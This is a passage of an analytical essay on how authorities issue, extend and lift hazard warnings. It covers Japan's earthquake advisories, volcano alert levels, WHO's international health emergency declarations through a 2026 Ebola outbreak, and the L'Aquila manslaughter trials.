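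A weakness of Papale's proposal is the pressure it puts on scientists. If officials announce that they will evacuate at 10%, a scientist hesitating between 9% and 11% knows that the choice will decide whether people are evacuated. Collecting several independent estimates would make it harder for one person to determine the outcome, but the pressure would remain. His approach makes most sense for a city such as Naples, where an evacuation would be extremely expensive and officials have years to agree on thresholds. Officials with a few hours and no statistician are more likely to act on a number from 1 to 5.

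### Japan's one-week advisories

Japan has two staged systems for responding when one large earthquake slightly raises the chance of a larger one.

The older one covers the Nankai Trough, off the Pacific coast, where great earthquakes strike every century or two. In 2024 the government put the chance of the next one at 70% to 80% within 30 years, or about 1 in 1,100 in a typical week. The main steps are:

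| What happens | Official response | What people should do |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquake of about magnitude 6.8 or more in the area | A panel of experts meets | Wait for its finding |
| Panel confirms magnitude 7 or more | Advisory for one week | Check preparations and be ready to leave |
| Magnitude 8 or more on the plate boundary | Warning for one week, then an advisory for another | Leave beforehand if a tsunami would arrive too fast to escape |

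Unusual slow movement of the fault can also lead to an advisory.

The Japan Meteorological Agency issued the first advisory on 8 August 2024, about two and a half hours after a magnitude 7.1 earthquake off Kyushu. The probability of a larger earthquake came from worldwide records, in which 6 of 1,437 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more were followed within a week by a nearby earthquake of about magnitude 8 or more. That probability, about 0.4%, was four or five times the normal level, but the chance that no such earthquake would follow within the week was still above 99%.

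The government asked people in 707 municipalities to check their emergency supplies and escape routes, and otherwise to carry on with daily life. It ended this request after a week, when no great earthquake had followed. Officials set the limit at a week mainly because they judged that people could not keep up extra precautions for much longer. The danger declines gradually and continues after the week ends.

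The advisory came just before the Obon holiday, when many Japanese families travel. Some towns closed their beaches, trains slowed on part of the high-speed line between Tokyo and Osaka, and many travellers cancelled bookings. Takahide Kiuchi, an economist at Nomura Research Institute, estimated the loss in travel spending at ¥196 billion, or about US$1.3 billion.

If that whole sum counted as the cost of the advisory, the advisory would have to avert a loss of about ¥47 trillion in a great earthquake to satisfy the cost-loss rule (¥196 billion divided by 0.42%). At ¥150 million per life, close to the US$1 million used in the L'Aquila calculation, that is more than 300,000 lives. The government's worst-case estimate for a Nankai earthquake was then about 323,000 deaths, so the advisory would have had to prevent nearly all of those deaths.

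This test is too strict, because travellers kept the money they did not spend and could use it elsewhere. A higher value per life would also make the test easier to pass. But much of the cost came from closures and cancellations that the government had not asked for. A measure with few formal requirements can become expensive if each town and company has to decide for itself how cautious to be.

The panel met again on 13 January 2025, after another earthquake off Kyushu. It found that the earthquake had not reached magnitude 7, and the agency issued no advisory.

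The second system began in December 2022 and covers the coast from Hokkaido to Chiba, near Tokyo. It is a response to the 2011 disaster, when a large foreshock came before the main earthquake. An earthquake of magnitude 7 or more in the area triggers an advisory without a meeting of experts. The advisory lasts a week, and the system has no higher stage at which people evacuate in advance.

The agency first issued this advisory early on 9 December 2025, after a magnitude 7.5 earthquake off Aomori. The April 2026 advisory was the second. No larger earthquake followed either one. If the chance of a magnitude 8 or above is 1% each time, the probability that neither advisory is followed by one is about 98%, so this record is almost no evidence against the 1% estimate.

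The government expected to issue about one such advisory every two years. If each has a 1% chance of proving correct, residents would wait about 200 years on average for one that does. The region has had two such sequences since 1963, so 1% may be too low for this coast, though two cases are too few to be sure. Either way, the system can last only if residents are asked to do very little in response to each advisory.

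### The US swine flu programme, 1976

US health officials responded to the swine influenza at Fort Dix by going straight to a plan to vaccinate the whole population, rather than acting in stages. The virus seemed related to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. In March 1976 David Sencer, the head of the US Centers for Disease Control, recommended making enough vaccine for everyone and giving it before the next winter. President Gerald Ford announced the programme on 24 March, and Congress provided US$135 million.

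The plan did not set a later date for deciding whether the injections were still justified. No further outbreaks appeared over the summer, but vaccinations began on 1 October. Officials suspended them on 16 December because of cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome. Later studies estimated about one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or over 400 among the more than 40 million who were vaccinated.

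Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg reviewed the swine flu vaccination programme for the US health secretary in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978) and argued that making the vaccine and giving it should have been separate decisions. Production takes months, so it had to begin in the spring, when officials knew little. The injections could have waited for a sign that the virus was spreading. The two steps also have different cost-loss thresholds, because an unused stockpile wastes money, while an unnecessary injection can also harm a healthy person.

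Supporters of the programme replied that a stockpile might come too late. Influenza can spread across a country within weeks, and a vaccine takes about two weeks to protect someone. The objection was serious, because the programme took 11 weeks to vaccinate 40 million people in a country of more than 200 million. Officials could have reduced the problem by vaccinating those at highest risk first and storing the rest of the vaccine, but they would still have needed to estimate how quickly they could deliver the stored doses.

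In any staged response, officials can safely postpone a severe measure only if they will have time to complete it after stronger evidence arrives.

### Standing down

The authority that raises an alert usually lowers it too. At Pinatubo this was the director of PHIVOLCS. Punongbayan and colleagues stress that only one person or group should have the power to set the level. Under the Pinatubo scale, PHIVOLCS would wait at least a week after activity fell before lowering the alert from Level 4 to Level 3, and at least another 72 hours before lowering it from Level 3 to Level 2.

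The scale included these waits because a volcano can become quieter shortly before it erupts. Rising magma may stop breaking rock once it is near the surface, or it may stall briefly as it loses gas. At Pinatubo, sulphur dioxide emissions increased tenfold in late May 1991 and then dropped sharply by early June. The drop puzzled the scientists, but they did not treat it as good news, and the large explosions began a week later. The revised scale of 1992 lengthened both waits to two weeks.

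Officials can lower the alert level without reopening the whole area. When PHIVOLCS lowered its alert to Level 2 in December 1991, it kept the 10-kilometre zone closed because rain falling on the hot deposits could still cause explosions.

A fixed wait protects against a short lull but doesn't depend on how much the evacuees are losing. Woo (2015), in *Decision-making on Population Return At the End of an Eruption*, proposes asking each day whether they should stay away one more day. Another day away means more accommodation costs and lost income, but it protects people from the small chance that an eruption begins that day. They should go home when the cost exceeds the value of that protection.

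For example, an evacuation around Vesuvius costing €8,000 per person over three months costs about €89 a day. Dividing €89 by €800,000 per life gives about 1 in 9,000, so people should return once their chance of dying in an eruption that starts that day is below that. If staying away would save one in ten of them, as Marzocchi and Woo assumed, this corresponds to a daily chance of an eruption of about 1 in 900. Over 90 days, that adds up to roughly 10%, the same threshold as for leaving.

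If people go home and have to leave again, the second evacuation brings new costs and may damage trust, which is a reason to wait somewhat longer before letting them return. But each day away may cost more than the last as savings run out and crops fail. Woo thinks a simple precautionary approach may be enough when society can manage the disruption, but that farmers and others whose livelihoods are at stake need a closer comparison.

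People who had evacuated from around Mount Agung, in Bali, went home before it erupted. An earlier eruption, in 1963, had killed more than 1,000 people. On 22 September 2017, after a sharp rise in earthquakes, Indonesia's volcano agency raised the alert to the highest of its four levels, and about 140,000 people left. The earthquakes declined markedly in late October. On 29 October the agency lowered the alert by one level and reduced the closed area, so many evacuees could return.

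Agung began to erupt on 21 November, 23 days after the agency lowered the alert. The agency returned to the highest level on 27 November, by which time ash had closed Bali's international airport. An extra two weeks at the highest level would have ended before the eruption. Nobody could have known in October that an extra month would be enough, and a month away from home is a heavy burden if no eruption follows. The agency had kept the area nearest the crater closed, which limited the harm from lowering the alert too soon.

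The alert at Campi Flegrei, a wide volcanic basin west of Naples, has lasted far longer. The ground there had been rising since 2005, and Italy raised the alert from green to yellow, the second of four levels, in December 2012. It was still yellow in mid-2025, after two earthquakes of magnitude 4.6 that year, among the strongest there in decades. Yellow therefore covered both the fairly mild unrest of 2013 and a period when earthquakes were damaging buildings.

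Officials have reasons not to raise or lower the alert level. Lowering it to green would be hard to justify while the ground is rising. At orange, the authorities would evacuate hospitals and prisons and help residents who chose to leave. At red, about 500,000 people would have to leave within 72 hours. During similar unrest in 1983 and 1984, the authorities moved about 40,000 people out of Pozzuoli, the town at the centre of the basin, and no eruption followed.

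After years at yellow alert, residents may assume that nothing is happening, and people have died at volcanoes on a low alert level. Earthquakes can also kill people in Pozzuoli without an eruption. In 2023 the Italian government ordered a separate emergency plan for the earthquakes and ground movement, so that officials could inspect weak buildings and evacuate residents without declaring that an eruption was more likely.

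## Who may declare an international emergency: the World Health Organization

Italy sets its own alert level for Campi Flegrei because an eruption there would mainly threaten people in Italy. An epidemic can spread abroad, so other governments need a warning too, but the warning can reduce tourism and trade in the affected country. Governments have agreed that one person, the Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, should decide when to issue it. The formal warning is called a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC).

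The Director-General's power comes from the International Health Regulations, a treaty that took effect in 2007. An earlier version covered only a few named diseases, so it was little use in 2003 against SARS, a new lung disease that killed about one patient in ten. The current Regulations cover any event that could endanger public health in other countries, even if nobody knows its cause. In 2024, after COVID-19, governments agreed on amendments that took effect on 19 September 2025.

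### How an outbreak becomes an international emergency

The procedure starts in the country where the outbreak occurs. Its health officials have to answer four questions, listed by PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas:

- Does the event have a serious effect on public health?
- Is it unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a real chance that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a real chance that other countries will restrict travel or trade because of it?

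If the answer to any two of the questions is yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours. For a few diseases, such as smallpox and SARS, officials skip the questions and must report even a single case. For others, including Ebola and cholera, they must always go through the questions.

Two yes answers out of four is a low bar for notifying WHO, but WHO does not normally pass a notification on to other governments unless there is an emergency or another strong reason. The fourth question is odd because it makes other countries' likely overreaction a reason to report an outbreak, even though fear of that overreaction is also a reason governments hide outbreaks.

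WHO can also follow up news stories or doctors' reports and ask the government to verify them. If the government refuses to cooperate, WHO can tell other countries what it knows. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) reproduces the amended passages of the treaty, which change the wording from WHO "may" do this to WHO "should" do this if the risk is large enough.

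A Director-General who believes a PHEIC is under way must consult the affected government. If the two agree, the Director-General asks an Emergency Committee of outside experts what measures to recommend. If they still disagree after 48 hours, the committee also advises whether the event is a PHEIC. The government can present its case to the committee, but it has no veto and cannot postpone the meeting.

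The Director-General picks the emergency committee's members from a roster of experts. At least one should be an expert nominated by the affected country. WHO's *Third Meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee* (2025) describes a meeting about mpox, a viral disease. A WHO lawyer explained the members' role, an ethics officer covered the rules on declaring interests, and officials from affected countries gave their views. The committee then advised unanimously that the emergency should continue. Its advice is not binding, and the Director-General makes the final decision.

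A PHEIC has to meet three criteria:

1. It is an extraordinary event.
2. It poses a public health risk to other countries through the international spread of disease.
3. It potentially requires a coordinated international response.

The criteria specify no probability or number of cases. Two experts can therefore agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether an outbreak is "extraordinary". The criteria also leave out the harm a declaration might do.

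The 2024 amendments added a higher level, the "pandemic emergency". This is a PHEIC caused by a communicable disease that is spreading widely in several countries, exceeding their health systems' capacity and causing substantial social or economic disruption. The Director-General can declare one when there is a high risk of these effects, before they occur. The event must also require rapid international action across whole governments and societies. The higher level gives WHO no power to compel anyone, so it is mainly a stronger warning.

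After declaring a PHEIC, the Director-General issues temporary recommendations, such as screening travellers for fever. These expire after three months, but the Director-General can extend them by up to three months at a time. They are also supposed to end by the second yearly meeting of WHO's member governments after the declaration, but the polio emergency declared in May 2014 still had temporary recommendations in force in late 2025. Officials have to review a measure that has an expiry date, but they can keep renewing it.

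Governments do not have to follow the recommendations. Under Article 43 of the treaty they can also impose stricter measures, provided these have a scientific basis and restrict travel and trade no more than necessary. They must notify WHO within 48 hours of measures that significantly interfere with travel or trade, and WHO can ask them to reconsider.

### The nine declarations

| Emergency | Declared | Committee's advice at the time | Ended |
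|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | 25 April 2009 | In favour | August 2010 |
| Polio | 5 May 2014 | In favour | Still in force in late 2025 |
| Ebola, West Africa | 8 August 2014 | In favour | March 2016 |
| Birth defects linked to Zika | 1 February 2016 | In favour | November 2016 |
| Ebola, Democratic Republic of the Congo | 17 July 2019 | In favour, at its fourth meeting | June 2020 |
| COVID-19 | 30 January 2020 | In favour, after an even split a week earlier | May 2023 |
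| Mpox | 23 July 2022 | No consensus, with most members against | May 2023 |
| Mpox, second emergency | 14 August 2024 | In favour | September 2025 |
| Bundibugyo Ebola | 17 May 2026 | Had not yet met | Still in force in November 2026 |

In April 2009 a new influenza virus appeared in Mexico and the United States. Early reports from Mexico City listed about 850 cases of pneumonia, 59 of them fatal, which suggested that about 7% of patients were dying. Margaret Chan, then Director-General of the World Health Organization, declared the first public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) on 25 April. The share of infected people who died turned out to be far below 1%, since hospitals see mainly the sickest people.

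In June she also declared phase six, the highest level on a separate pandemic scale. The scale measured how widely a virus had spread, not how dangerous it was. Some governments had contracts that committed them to buying vaccine once WHO declared phase six, and they ended up with millions of unused doses.

A committee of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly accused WHO of exaggerating the danger. An investigation by the *British Medical Journal* found that some experts who had helped write WHO's earlier influenza guidance had taken fees from companies that made influenza drugs. WHO had kept the names of the Emergency Committee's members secret to protect them from outside pressure, but the secrecy made critics more suspicious.

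Harvey Fineberg, who co-wrote the review of the 1976 swine flu programme, led the official inquiry. His committee reported in 2011 that it had found no evidence of commercial influence on WHO's decisions. It criticised WHO for lacking a good measure of severity and for keeping the names of its emergency committee members secret. WHO now publishes those names. Because WHO had convened the inquiry, sceptics had some reason to want another opinion. But the virus spread around the world, and a later estimate put first-year deaths at 150,000 to 575,000. The PHEIC was therefore not a false alarm, although governments had tied expensive vaccine orders to the wrong measure.

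Chan acted much more slowly in West Africa. Guinea reported an Ebola outbreak in March 2014, and in June the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières warned that it was out of control. Internal emails that journalists later obtained show that WHO officials discussed declaring an emergency that month but worried that the affected countries would take it as a hostile act. Chan declared the emergency on 8 August, after 1,711 reported cases and 932 deaths. The epidemic eventually infected nearly 29,000 people and killed more than 11,300, according to BusinessLIVE's *Red Cross warns of halt to reining in Ebola* (2019). About 94% of the cases came after the declaration, though nobody can say how many an earlier one would have prevented.

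A declaration can also help produce better evidence. In early 2016 doctors in Brazil suspected that the Zika virus was causing birth defects, but nobody had proved it. Chan declared an emergency over the birth defects and related nerve disorders, not the virus, partly to speed up research into the cause. Within months, scientists broadly accepted the link.

### When the committee hesitates

An Ebola outbreak began in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo in August 2018. By May 2019 it had killed more than 1,100 people, and the Red Cross had received less than half the money it had requested for the response. In June the disease killed a five-year-old boy and his grandmother in Uganda. The Emergency Committee then met for the third time and again advised that the outbreak did not meet all the criteria for an international emergency, according to Global Times' *DR Congo Ebola outbreak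 not considered health emergency of int'l concern*.

That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the criteria. Ebola had already crossed a border, and the committee itself was complaining about a lack of money. Its acting chair said that a declaration would gain little and could do a lot of harm, apparently by provoking restrictions on travel and trade. This was a reasonable argument about harms and benefits, but the committee presented its answer as a finding about the outbreak. Papale criticized volcanologists who set alert levels for doing the same.

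The new Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared the emergency in July after a case reached the city of Goma, on the Rwandan border. A week later the World Bank announced up to US$300 million for the response, although it may have planned to do so anyway. The outbreak ended in June 2020 after about 3,500 cases and 2,300 deaths.

The committee hesitated again over COVID-19. When it met on 22 and 23 January 2020, WHO knew of 581 cases, nearly all of them in China, and members split roughly evenly over whether to recommend declaring a PHEIC. Some thought it was too early because the only options were a PHEIC or no declaration, and the committee suggested creating an intermediate level. Tedros did not declare a PHEIC then. By 30 January there were 7,818 confirmed cases in 19 countries, about 13 times as many, though part of the increase came from more testing. The committee now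 supported a declaration, and Tedros made one that day.

An independent panel led by two former heads of government, Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, concluded in 2021 that WHO could have declared the emergency a week earlier. It also found that many governments spent February waiting to see what would happen, which probably did more harm than the late declaration. Many people took the danger seriously only on 11 March, when Tedros called COVID-19 a pandemic, a word that had no legal effect at the time. In 2024 governments added a level above the PHEIC instead of the intermediate level the committee had suggested.

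In July 2022 Tedros overrode the committee and declared mpox an international emergency. It had spread to about 75 countries and territories, with more than 16,000 cases but only five deaths. Nine members opposed a declaration and six supported one. Tedros said he was acting as a tie-breaker. The vote was not tied, but he was entitled to decide. Cases started falling within weeks. The declaration may have helped, but many people at risk had already changed their behaviour, and some countries had already started vaccinating. Publishing the split was still useful because it showed governments how uncertain the experts were.

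### The Ebola declaration of 17 May 2026

On 15 May 2026 the DRC announced an outbreak of Ebola in Ituri, a northeastern province with heavy fighting. The cause was Bundibugyo virus, a rare relative of the virus behind most Ebola outbreaks, and it had no approved vaccine or treatment. Tedros declared a PHEIC two days later.

He had very few confirmed cases as evidence. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) lists 8 confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths in Ituri, plus 2 confirmed cases in Kampala, the capital of Uganda. In West Africa, Chan had waited until there were more than 1,000 confirmed cases.

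But the evidence pointed to a much larger outbreak. Laboratories had found the virus in 8 of the first 13 samples. If the same share of the 246 suspected patients had it, about 150 people were infected. This estimate is rough because doctors may have sampled the most obvious cases first.

The two patients in Kampala also gave a rough indication of the outbreak's size. Both had travelled from the DRC, they had no apparent link to each other, and their cases came to light within 24 hours of each other. If 1 in 100 infected people travelled to Kampala and were tested there (a made-up rate), two cases would suggest about 200 infections, though with so few cases the true number could easily be several times higher or lower.

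WHO also had reports of unusual clusters of deaths across Ituri, and at least four health workers had died, which suggested that the virus was spreading inside clinics. It judged the event extraordinary because of these signs, the fighting and the lack of a vaccine. The cases in Kampala proved international spread, and the affected countries needed outside help to find and control the disease. The argument that the event met all three criteria was strong even though the size of the outbreak was unknown.

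WHO's first statement wrongly included a confirmed case in Kinshasa, the DRC's capital; a second test was negative. WHO corrected the statement the same day and added a note showing the old and new wording. In Guadeloupe, officials had waited more than five weeks for a correction about the volcanic glass. WHO's correction was also less important than the one in Guadeloupe, because the argument for an emergency did not depend on the Kinshasa patient.

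This was the first time a Director-General had declared a PHEIC before convening a committee, according to WHO (2026). Tedros said he had consulted the health ministers of both countries and acted first because the situation was urgent. The treaty appears to allow this, since a Director-General who agrees with the affected governments that there is an emergency consults the committee about recommendations. But the same article lists the committee's advice among the things a Director-General must consider before deciding, so a critic could argue that he should have waited.

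The committee met on 19 May and agreed with him, so acting first saved only about two days. By then suspected cases had risen to almost 600. Two days can matter when an outbreak is growing that fast, but experts may find it harder to disagree with a declaration that is already public, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would have been beforehand.

Tedros and the committee also agreed that this was not a pandemic emergency. WHO considered the risk high in the region but low elsewhere. WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) gives the full recommendations that it issued on 22 May for three groups of countries.

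| Countries | WHO's assessment of the risk | Examples of the recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| DRC and Uganda | Very high in the DRC, high in Uganda | Investigate possible cases within 24 hours, monitor patients' contacts for 21 days, screen departing travellers |
| Their neighbours | High | Prepare laboratories and response teams, look for clusters of unexplained deaths |
| All others | Low | Inform travellers, prepare to identify and isolate sick arrivals |

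The response was staged by location, with stricter measures where the danger was greater. A country in the second or third group that found a case would come under the recommendations for the first group. WHO advised against suspending flights from the affected countries or refusing entry to their travellers.

### Why the outbreak kept growing

The emergency was declared early, but the outbreak still became one of the worst Ebola epidemics on record. By 17 November the DRC had reported 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths, according to WHO (2026). The next day Tedros extended the emergency on the committee's advice.

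Tedros declared the emergency two days after the DRC announced the outbreak, but officials believe the virus had been spreading since February, about three months earlier, according to Africanews' *UN chief says additional $1.1 billion urgently needed to fight Ebola outbreak* (2026). CBS News' *Uganda closes its border with Congo over Ebola outbreak* (2026) reports that laboratories confirmed the virus weeks late because they had been testing for a more common type of Ebola.

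Cuts to foreign aid may have made that delay longer. Völkerrechtsblog's *A Lesson Not Learned* (2026), a legal analysis by Reza Khabook, notes that the United States had cancelled about 80% of its aid agency's global health awards. Thousands of community health workers who might have noticed unusual illnesses lost their jobs. This explanation is plausible, but the wrong tests would have caused some delay anyway.

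The declaration also brought WHO very little money directly. By 20 May Tedros had approved US$3.9 million from an emergency fund. The UN's response plan later called for US$2.13 billion, but by late August it was only 48% funded. Most of the money received came from the United States.

Even the money donors provided did not always reach the people doing the work. In October, Africa CDC, the African Union's public health agency, raised concerns about more than US$700 million in unaccounted-for aid, according to Associated Press' *Ebola Outbreak Remains Out of Control in DR Congo* (2026). In November, the agency said that donors had paid out more than US$900 million. Aid organisations said they had received only about a third of that, according to allAfrica's *L'ONG NRC demande «une approche plus globale et inclusive» dans la riposte* (2026). Health workers went on strike because their pay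 was months late, sometimes leaving patients without treatment.

Money could not make some areas safe to reach either. Armed groups were fighting in the worst-affected provinces, and attackers killed health workers and damaged clinics. Teams need to visit villages safely to trace who has been near a patient. By November, 80% of new cases were people health workers had not been monitoring. In the three weeks before 17 November, 452 of the 720 deaths (63%) occurred outside treatment centres, where patients could infect relatives and neighbours.

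In 2025 a smaller outbreak, of a more common type of Ebola, infected 64 people in Kasai, a province in the south of the DRC, and killed 45. The WHO did not declare a PHEIC. The area was remote, but health workers had an effective vaccine. They vaccinated more than 47,500 people, and the government declared the outbreak over within three months, according to allAfrica's *Democratic Republic of the Congo Declares End of 16th Ebola Outbreak* (2025). Kasai shows that a country can stop Ebola without an international declaration, though the two outbreaks differed in too many ways to isolate the effect of the vaccine.

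The 2026 response did have some successes. allAfrica's *Six Months On, Accessing Hard-to-Reach Communities Key to Halting Ebola Outbreak* (2026), a joint statement by the organisations involved, reports that the number of laboratories had grown from two to more than two dozen and that there were nearly 2,000 treatment beds. Most of the places where the outbreak began had it under control, and new cases in Bunia, Ituri's capital, had halved. But the virus kept reaching new areas, and 400 to 500 people were still testing positive each week.

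The declaration looks better if we judge it by international spread, which a PHEIC is mainly meant to limit. Uganda had no new cases between 16 July and the committee's second meeting in August, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). Kenya and Nigeria later found imported cases, and by mid-November both had started the 42-day countdown to declaring their outbreaks over. The warning may have helped these countries prepare, but they also had their own reasons to do so, and Uganda had dealt with Ebola several times before.

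### Travel bans

Governments ignored WHO's advice on travel. Within days of the declaration, the United States banned entry to travellers from the DRC, Uganda and South Sudan on the basis of nationality. Canada suspended immigration documents for residents of the same countries for 90 days, citing the football World Cup. South Sudan was not one of the two countries in WHO's declaration.

Khabook argues that blanket bans like these are hard to justify under Article 43. A ban based on nationality can keep out someone who has not been near the outbreak while admitting someone of another nationality who has. Screening people by where they have been would address the risk more directly and affect fewer travellers.

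Uganda faced restrictions and also imposed them. On 27 May it closed its border with the DRC, except for emergencies, cargo and security, after Congolese patients exposed some of its health workers to the virus. Trucks carrying fresh food waited for days at the Bwera crossing, according to allAfrica's *Uganda's Movement Restrictions Cripple Cross-Border Trade* (2026). In October, after a traveller who had passed through Uganda tested positive in Nigeria, the government also barred people who had been in the DRC from travelling through Uganda to other countries, according to allAfrica's *Uganda Restricts Transit for Travellers From DR Congo* (2026).

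WHO said in its declaration that border closures push people towards unmonitored crossings, which is a serious concern in Uganda, where many footpaths cross the border. It also said that closures "have no basis in science", which is too strong. Khabook cites studies of past outbreaks in which travel restrictions delayed the spread of disease without preventing it. A delay can be valuable if officials use it to prepare. Uganda stopped its outbreak while its border was largely closed, but it was also tracing contacts and isolating patients, so nobody can tell how much the closure helped.

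WHO repeated this advice in October, when it urged Kenya not to close its borders after the country's first Ebola case because screening and contact tracing would work better, according to allAfrica's *WHO Urges Kenya to Avoid Border Closures* (2026). A government may still prefer a ban, because it answers to its own citizens if they catch Ebola, while the traders and travellers who lose money mostly live elsewhere.

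### Where WHO's authority comes from

WHO cannot force countries to follow its advice. Its declarations matter because governments have accepted the procedure and because many ministers and judges take the declarations seriously. During COVID-19, governments cited WHO's emergency declaration in their own emergency decrees, and courts considered it when they reviewed restrictions.

Governments agreed to the treaty before they knew which country would have the next outbreak, so it is harder for one of them to complain later that WHO had no right to declare an emergency. The affected government gets a hearing and can propose ending the emergency, but it cannot block a declaration. A veto would seriously weaken a system meant to warn everyone else.

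The procedure also requires the Director-General to explain the decision. WHO has to publish the evidence behind its recommendations, along with the committee's membership and views. In 2026 outsiders could see the case counts and the reasons under each criterion, and judge whether they were convincing. Outside experts add only limited protection against a bad decision, because the Director-General chooses them and can overrule them.

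A country can also withdraw its consent. In June 2024 the US State Department said that the amendments fully respected countries' sovereignty, according to Congressional Research Service's *International Health Regulations Amendments*. A year later a new administration rejected them, arguing that they threatened American sovereignty, and in January 2026 the United States left WHO. It had been WHO's largest contributor, and WHO has since had to reduce programmes, including in the DRC and Uganda. The United States still provided most of the early money for the Ebola response, so a country outside WHO had considerable influence over whether WHO's plans could go ahead.

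The 2024 amendments did little about enforcement. They created a committee to help countries carry out the treaty, but its members must work in a "non-adversarial, non-punitive" way. A court or a system of fines might improve compliance, but governments would probably have refused to accept either, since the negotiations nearly collapsed even without them.

Honest reporting can also hurt the country that reports, and an equivalent body for AI might face the same problem. In November 2021 South African scientists quickly reported a new COVID-19 variant, Omicron, and many countries banned flights from southern Africa within days. allAfrica's *WHO Condemns Ebola Travel Restriction Against Uganda* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Tedros asked governments to lift restrictions on Uganda because it was reporting its Ebola cases openly.

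These costs can affect what a government reports. During an Ebola outbreak in Uganda in October 2022, WHO counted 63 confirmed and probable cases while the health ministry reported 43. The ministry was giving only confirmed cases, which is a legitimate way to count. But Daily Monitor's *Is Ebola spinning out of control?* links the limited reporting partly to complaints from the tourism industry that the numbers were scaring visitors away.

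Paying countries for some of the trade and tourism they lose after reporting an outbreak could reduce the temptation to hide one, but it would be hard to separate losses caused by the report from those caused by the disease itself. The 2024 amendments include a mechanism to help countries find money for detecting and preparing for outbreaks, but not to compensate them for reporting one.

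## Who answers for a wrong call: L'Aquila and later cases

Margaret Chan faced an official inquiry over her handling of the 2009 influenza pandemic. An earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, that same year led to the criminal trial of seven people who had advised on the danger or spoken about it in public. Prosecutors accused them of assessing the danger carelessly and reassuring residents, some of whom then stayed indoors and died. News reports often said, wrongly, that the seven were on trial for failing to predict the earthquake.

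### The week before the L'Aquila earthquake

In late 2008, small earthquakes began around L'Aquila, a city in central Italy. Giampaolo Giuliani, a local technician, warned that a large one was coming, based on his measurements of radon, a radioactive gas that seeps out of rock. Geologists rejected his method, and at least two of his predictions were false alarms, but residents had heard his warnings and were increasingly frightened.

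On 30 March 2009 a magnitude 4.1 earthquake struck, much stronger than the earlier ones. Guido Bertolaso, head of Italy's Civil Protection Department, arranged for the government's advisory body on disasters, the Major Risks Commission, to meet in L'Aquila the next day. In a recorded phone call with a regional official, he described the meeting as a media operation to reassure people, according to the Italian news agency AGI (2016).

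Accounts differ on what the experts concluded. Eos, the magazine of the American Geophysical Union, reports that their main conclusion was that a major earthquake was unlikely but could not be ruled out. Physics World's *L'Aquila verdict quashed* reports that they decided the swarm did not increase the risk. The first conclusion was reasonable, but the second was wrong because a swarm does raise the risk somewhat.

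Most residents heard a simpler message. In a television interview recorded a few hours before the meeting, Bertolaso's deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, said scientists had told him there was no danger because the small earthquakes were discharging energy. He agreed with the interviewer that people could relax with a glass of wine. The interview aired after the meeting, according to Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk*, so viewers could easily have taken it for the experts' conclusion.

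The claim about energy was false. An earthquake releases about 32 times as much energy as one that is one magnitude lower, so about 2,000 earthquakes of magnitude 4.1 would release as much as one of magnitude 6.3. The swarm had released far too little energy to make the city safer.

Many families in L'Aquila customarily went outside after a tremor. But some stayed in after two noticeable shocks, one late on 5 April and the other shortly after midnight. The magnitude 6.3 earthquake struck at 3:32 a.m. and killed 309 people. One resident told Nature (2011) that "anaesthetizing" official assurances had influenced his decision to stay indoors.

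### Three rulings

The Tribunale di L'Aquila (2012) tried the seven for jointly committing negligent manslaughter and negligent injury. The case concerned 29 of the deaths. Prosecutors argued that these victims would have gone outside if the defendants had not reassured them.

| Date | Court | The six other experts | De Bernardinis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 October 2012 | Trial court | Guilty, six years each | Guilty, six years |
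| 10 November 2014 | Appeal court | Acquitted | Guilty of 13 deaths, two years suspended |
| 20 November 2015 | Supreme Court | Acquittals upheld | Conviction upheld |

The trial judge, Marco Billi, gave each defendant two years more than the prosecutor had requested. He called their statements about the risk approximate, generic and ineffective, according to the Italian news site Blitz Quotidiano. He also faulted them for taking part uncritically in Bertolaso's media operation.

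Bertolaso was tried later and acquitted in September 2016, which left his deputy, De Bernardinis, as the only person finally convicted over the reassurance. Blitz Quotidiano reported that a lawyer for the victims had already called De Bernardinis the sole scapegoat after the 2014 ruling. The complaint has some force, because Bertolaso's recorded call also suggested that he had given De Bernardinis the idea about energy. But De Bernardinis broadcast that false idea to a frightened city, which is different from giving it to a colleague in private.

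### Did the reassurance cause the deaths?

The earthquake and the collapsing buildings killed the victims, so the prosecution had to show that the defendants' words had changed what the victims did that night. Italian lawyers call this psychological causation. It is hard to prove because the victims can no longer explain their decisions, and their relatives have to do it for them.

General evidence about behaviour is not enough to prove why a particular family stayed inside. Suppose, for illustration, that 40 in 100 families would normally stay inside after a tremor, and the interview raised that to 70. Of those 70 families, 40 would have stayed in anyway, so the chance that the interview made the difference for any one of them is 30/70, or 43%, far too low for a criminal conviction.

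The trial court relied partly on a general theory of how official statements influence people's behaviour. The appeal court looked for more specific evidence that each victim had stayed inside because of De Bernardinis's interview. It convicted him over 13 deaths and acquitted him over the other 16. This test was stricter and fairer to the defendant, but under it two people could die for the same reason and a court would convict only over the death of the one who had discussed the interview with a surviving relative.

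The experts were less directly connected to the deaths than De Bernardinis was. Their lawyers argued that nobody had shown a clear link between the meeting and what residents did, and that the experts were not responsible for what De Bernardinis said. He had recorded the interview before the meeting, so the experts could not have supplied its message there. It was also doubtful whether this was a formal meeting of the commission, since only four of the seven defendants were members and the quorum was ten.

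The courts therefore judged the experts on their assessment of the danger and the official on what he told the public. *Colpa informativa e cautele autoprotettive nelle zone ad alto rischio sismico* (Amato, Amato and colleagues, 2016) discusses the second kind of failure as negligence in informing people. Lucy Jones, a seismologist at USGS, told Physics World that the split outcome seemed appropriate because the scientists' analysis was technically correct, but added that scientists have to take responsibility for how the public receives their information.

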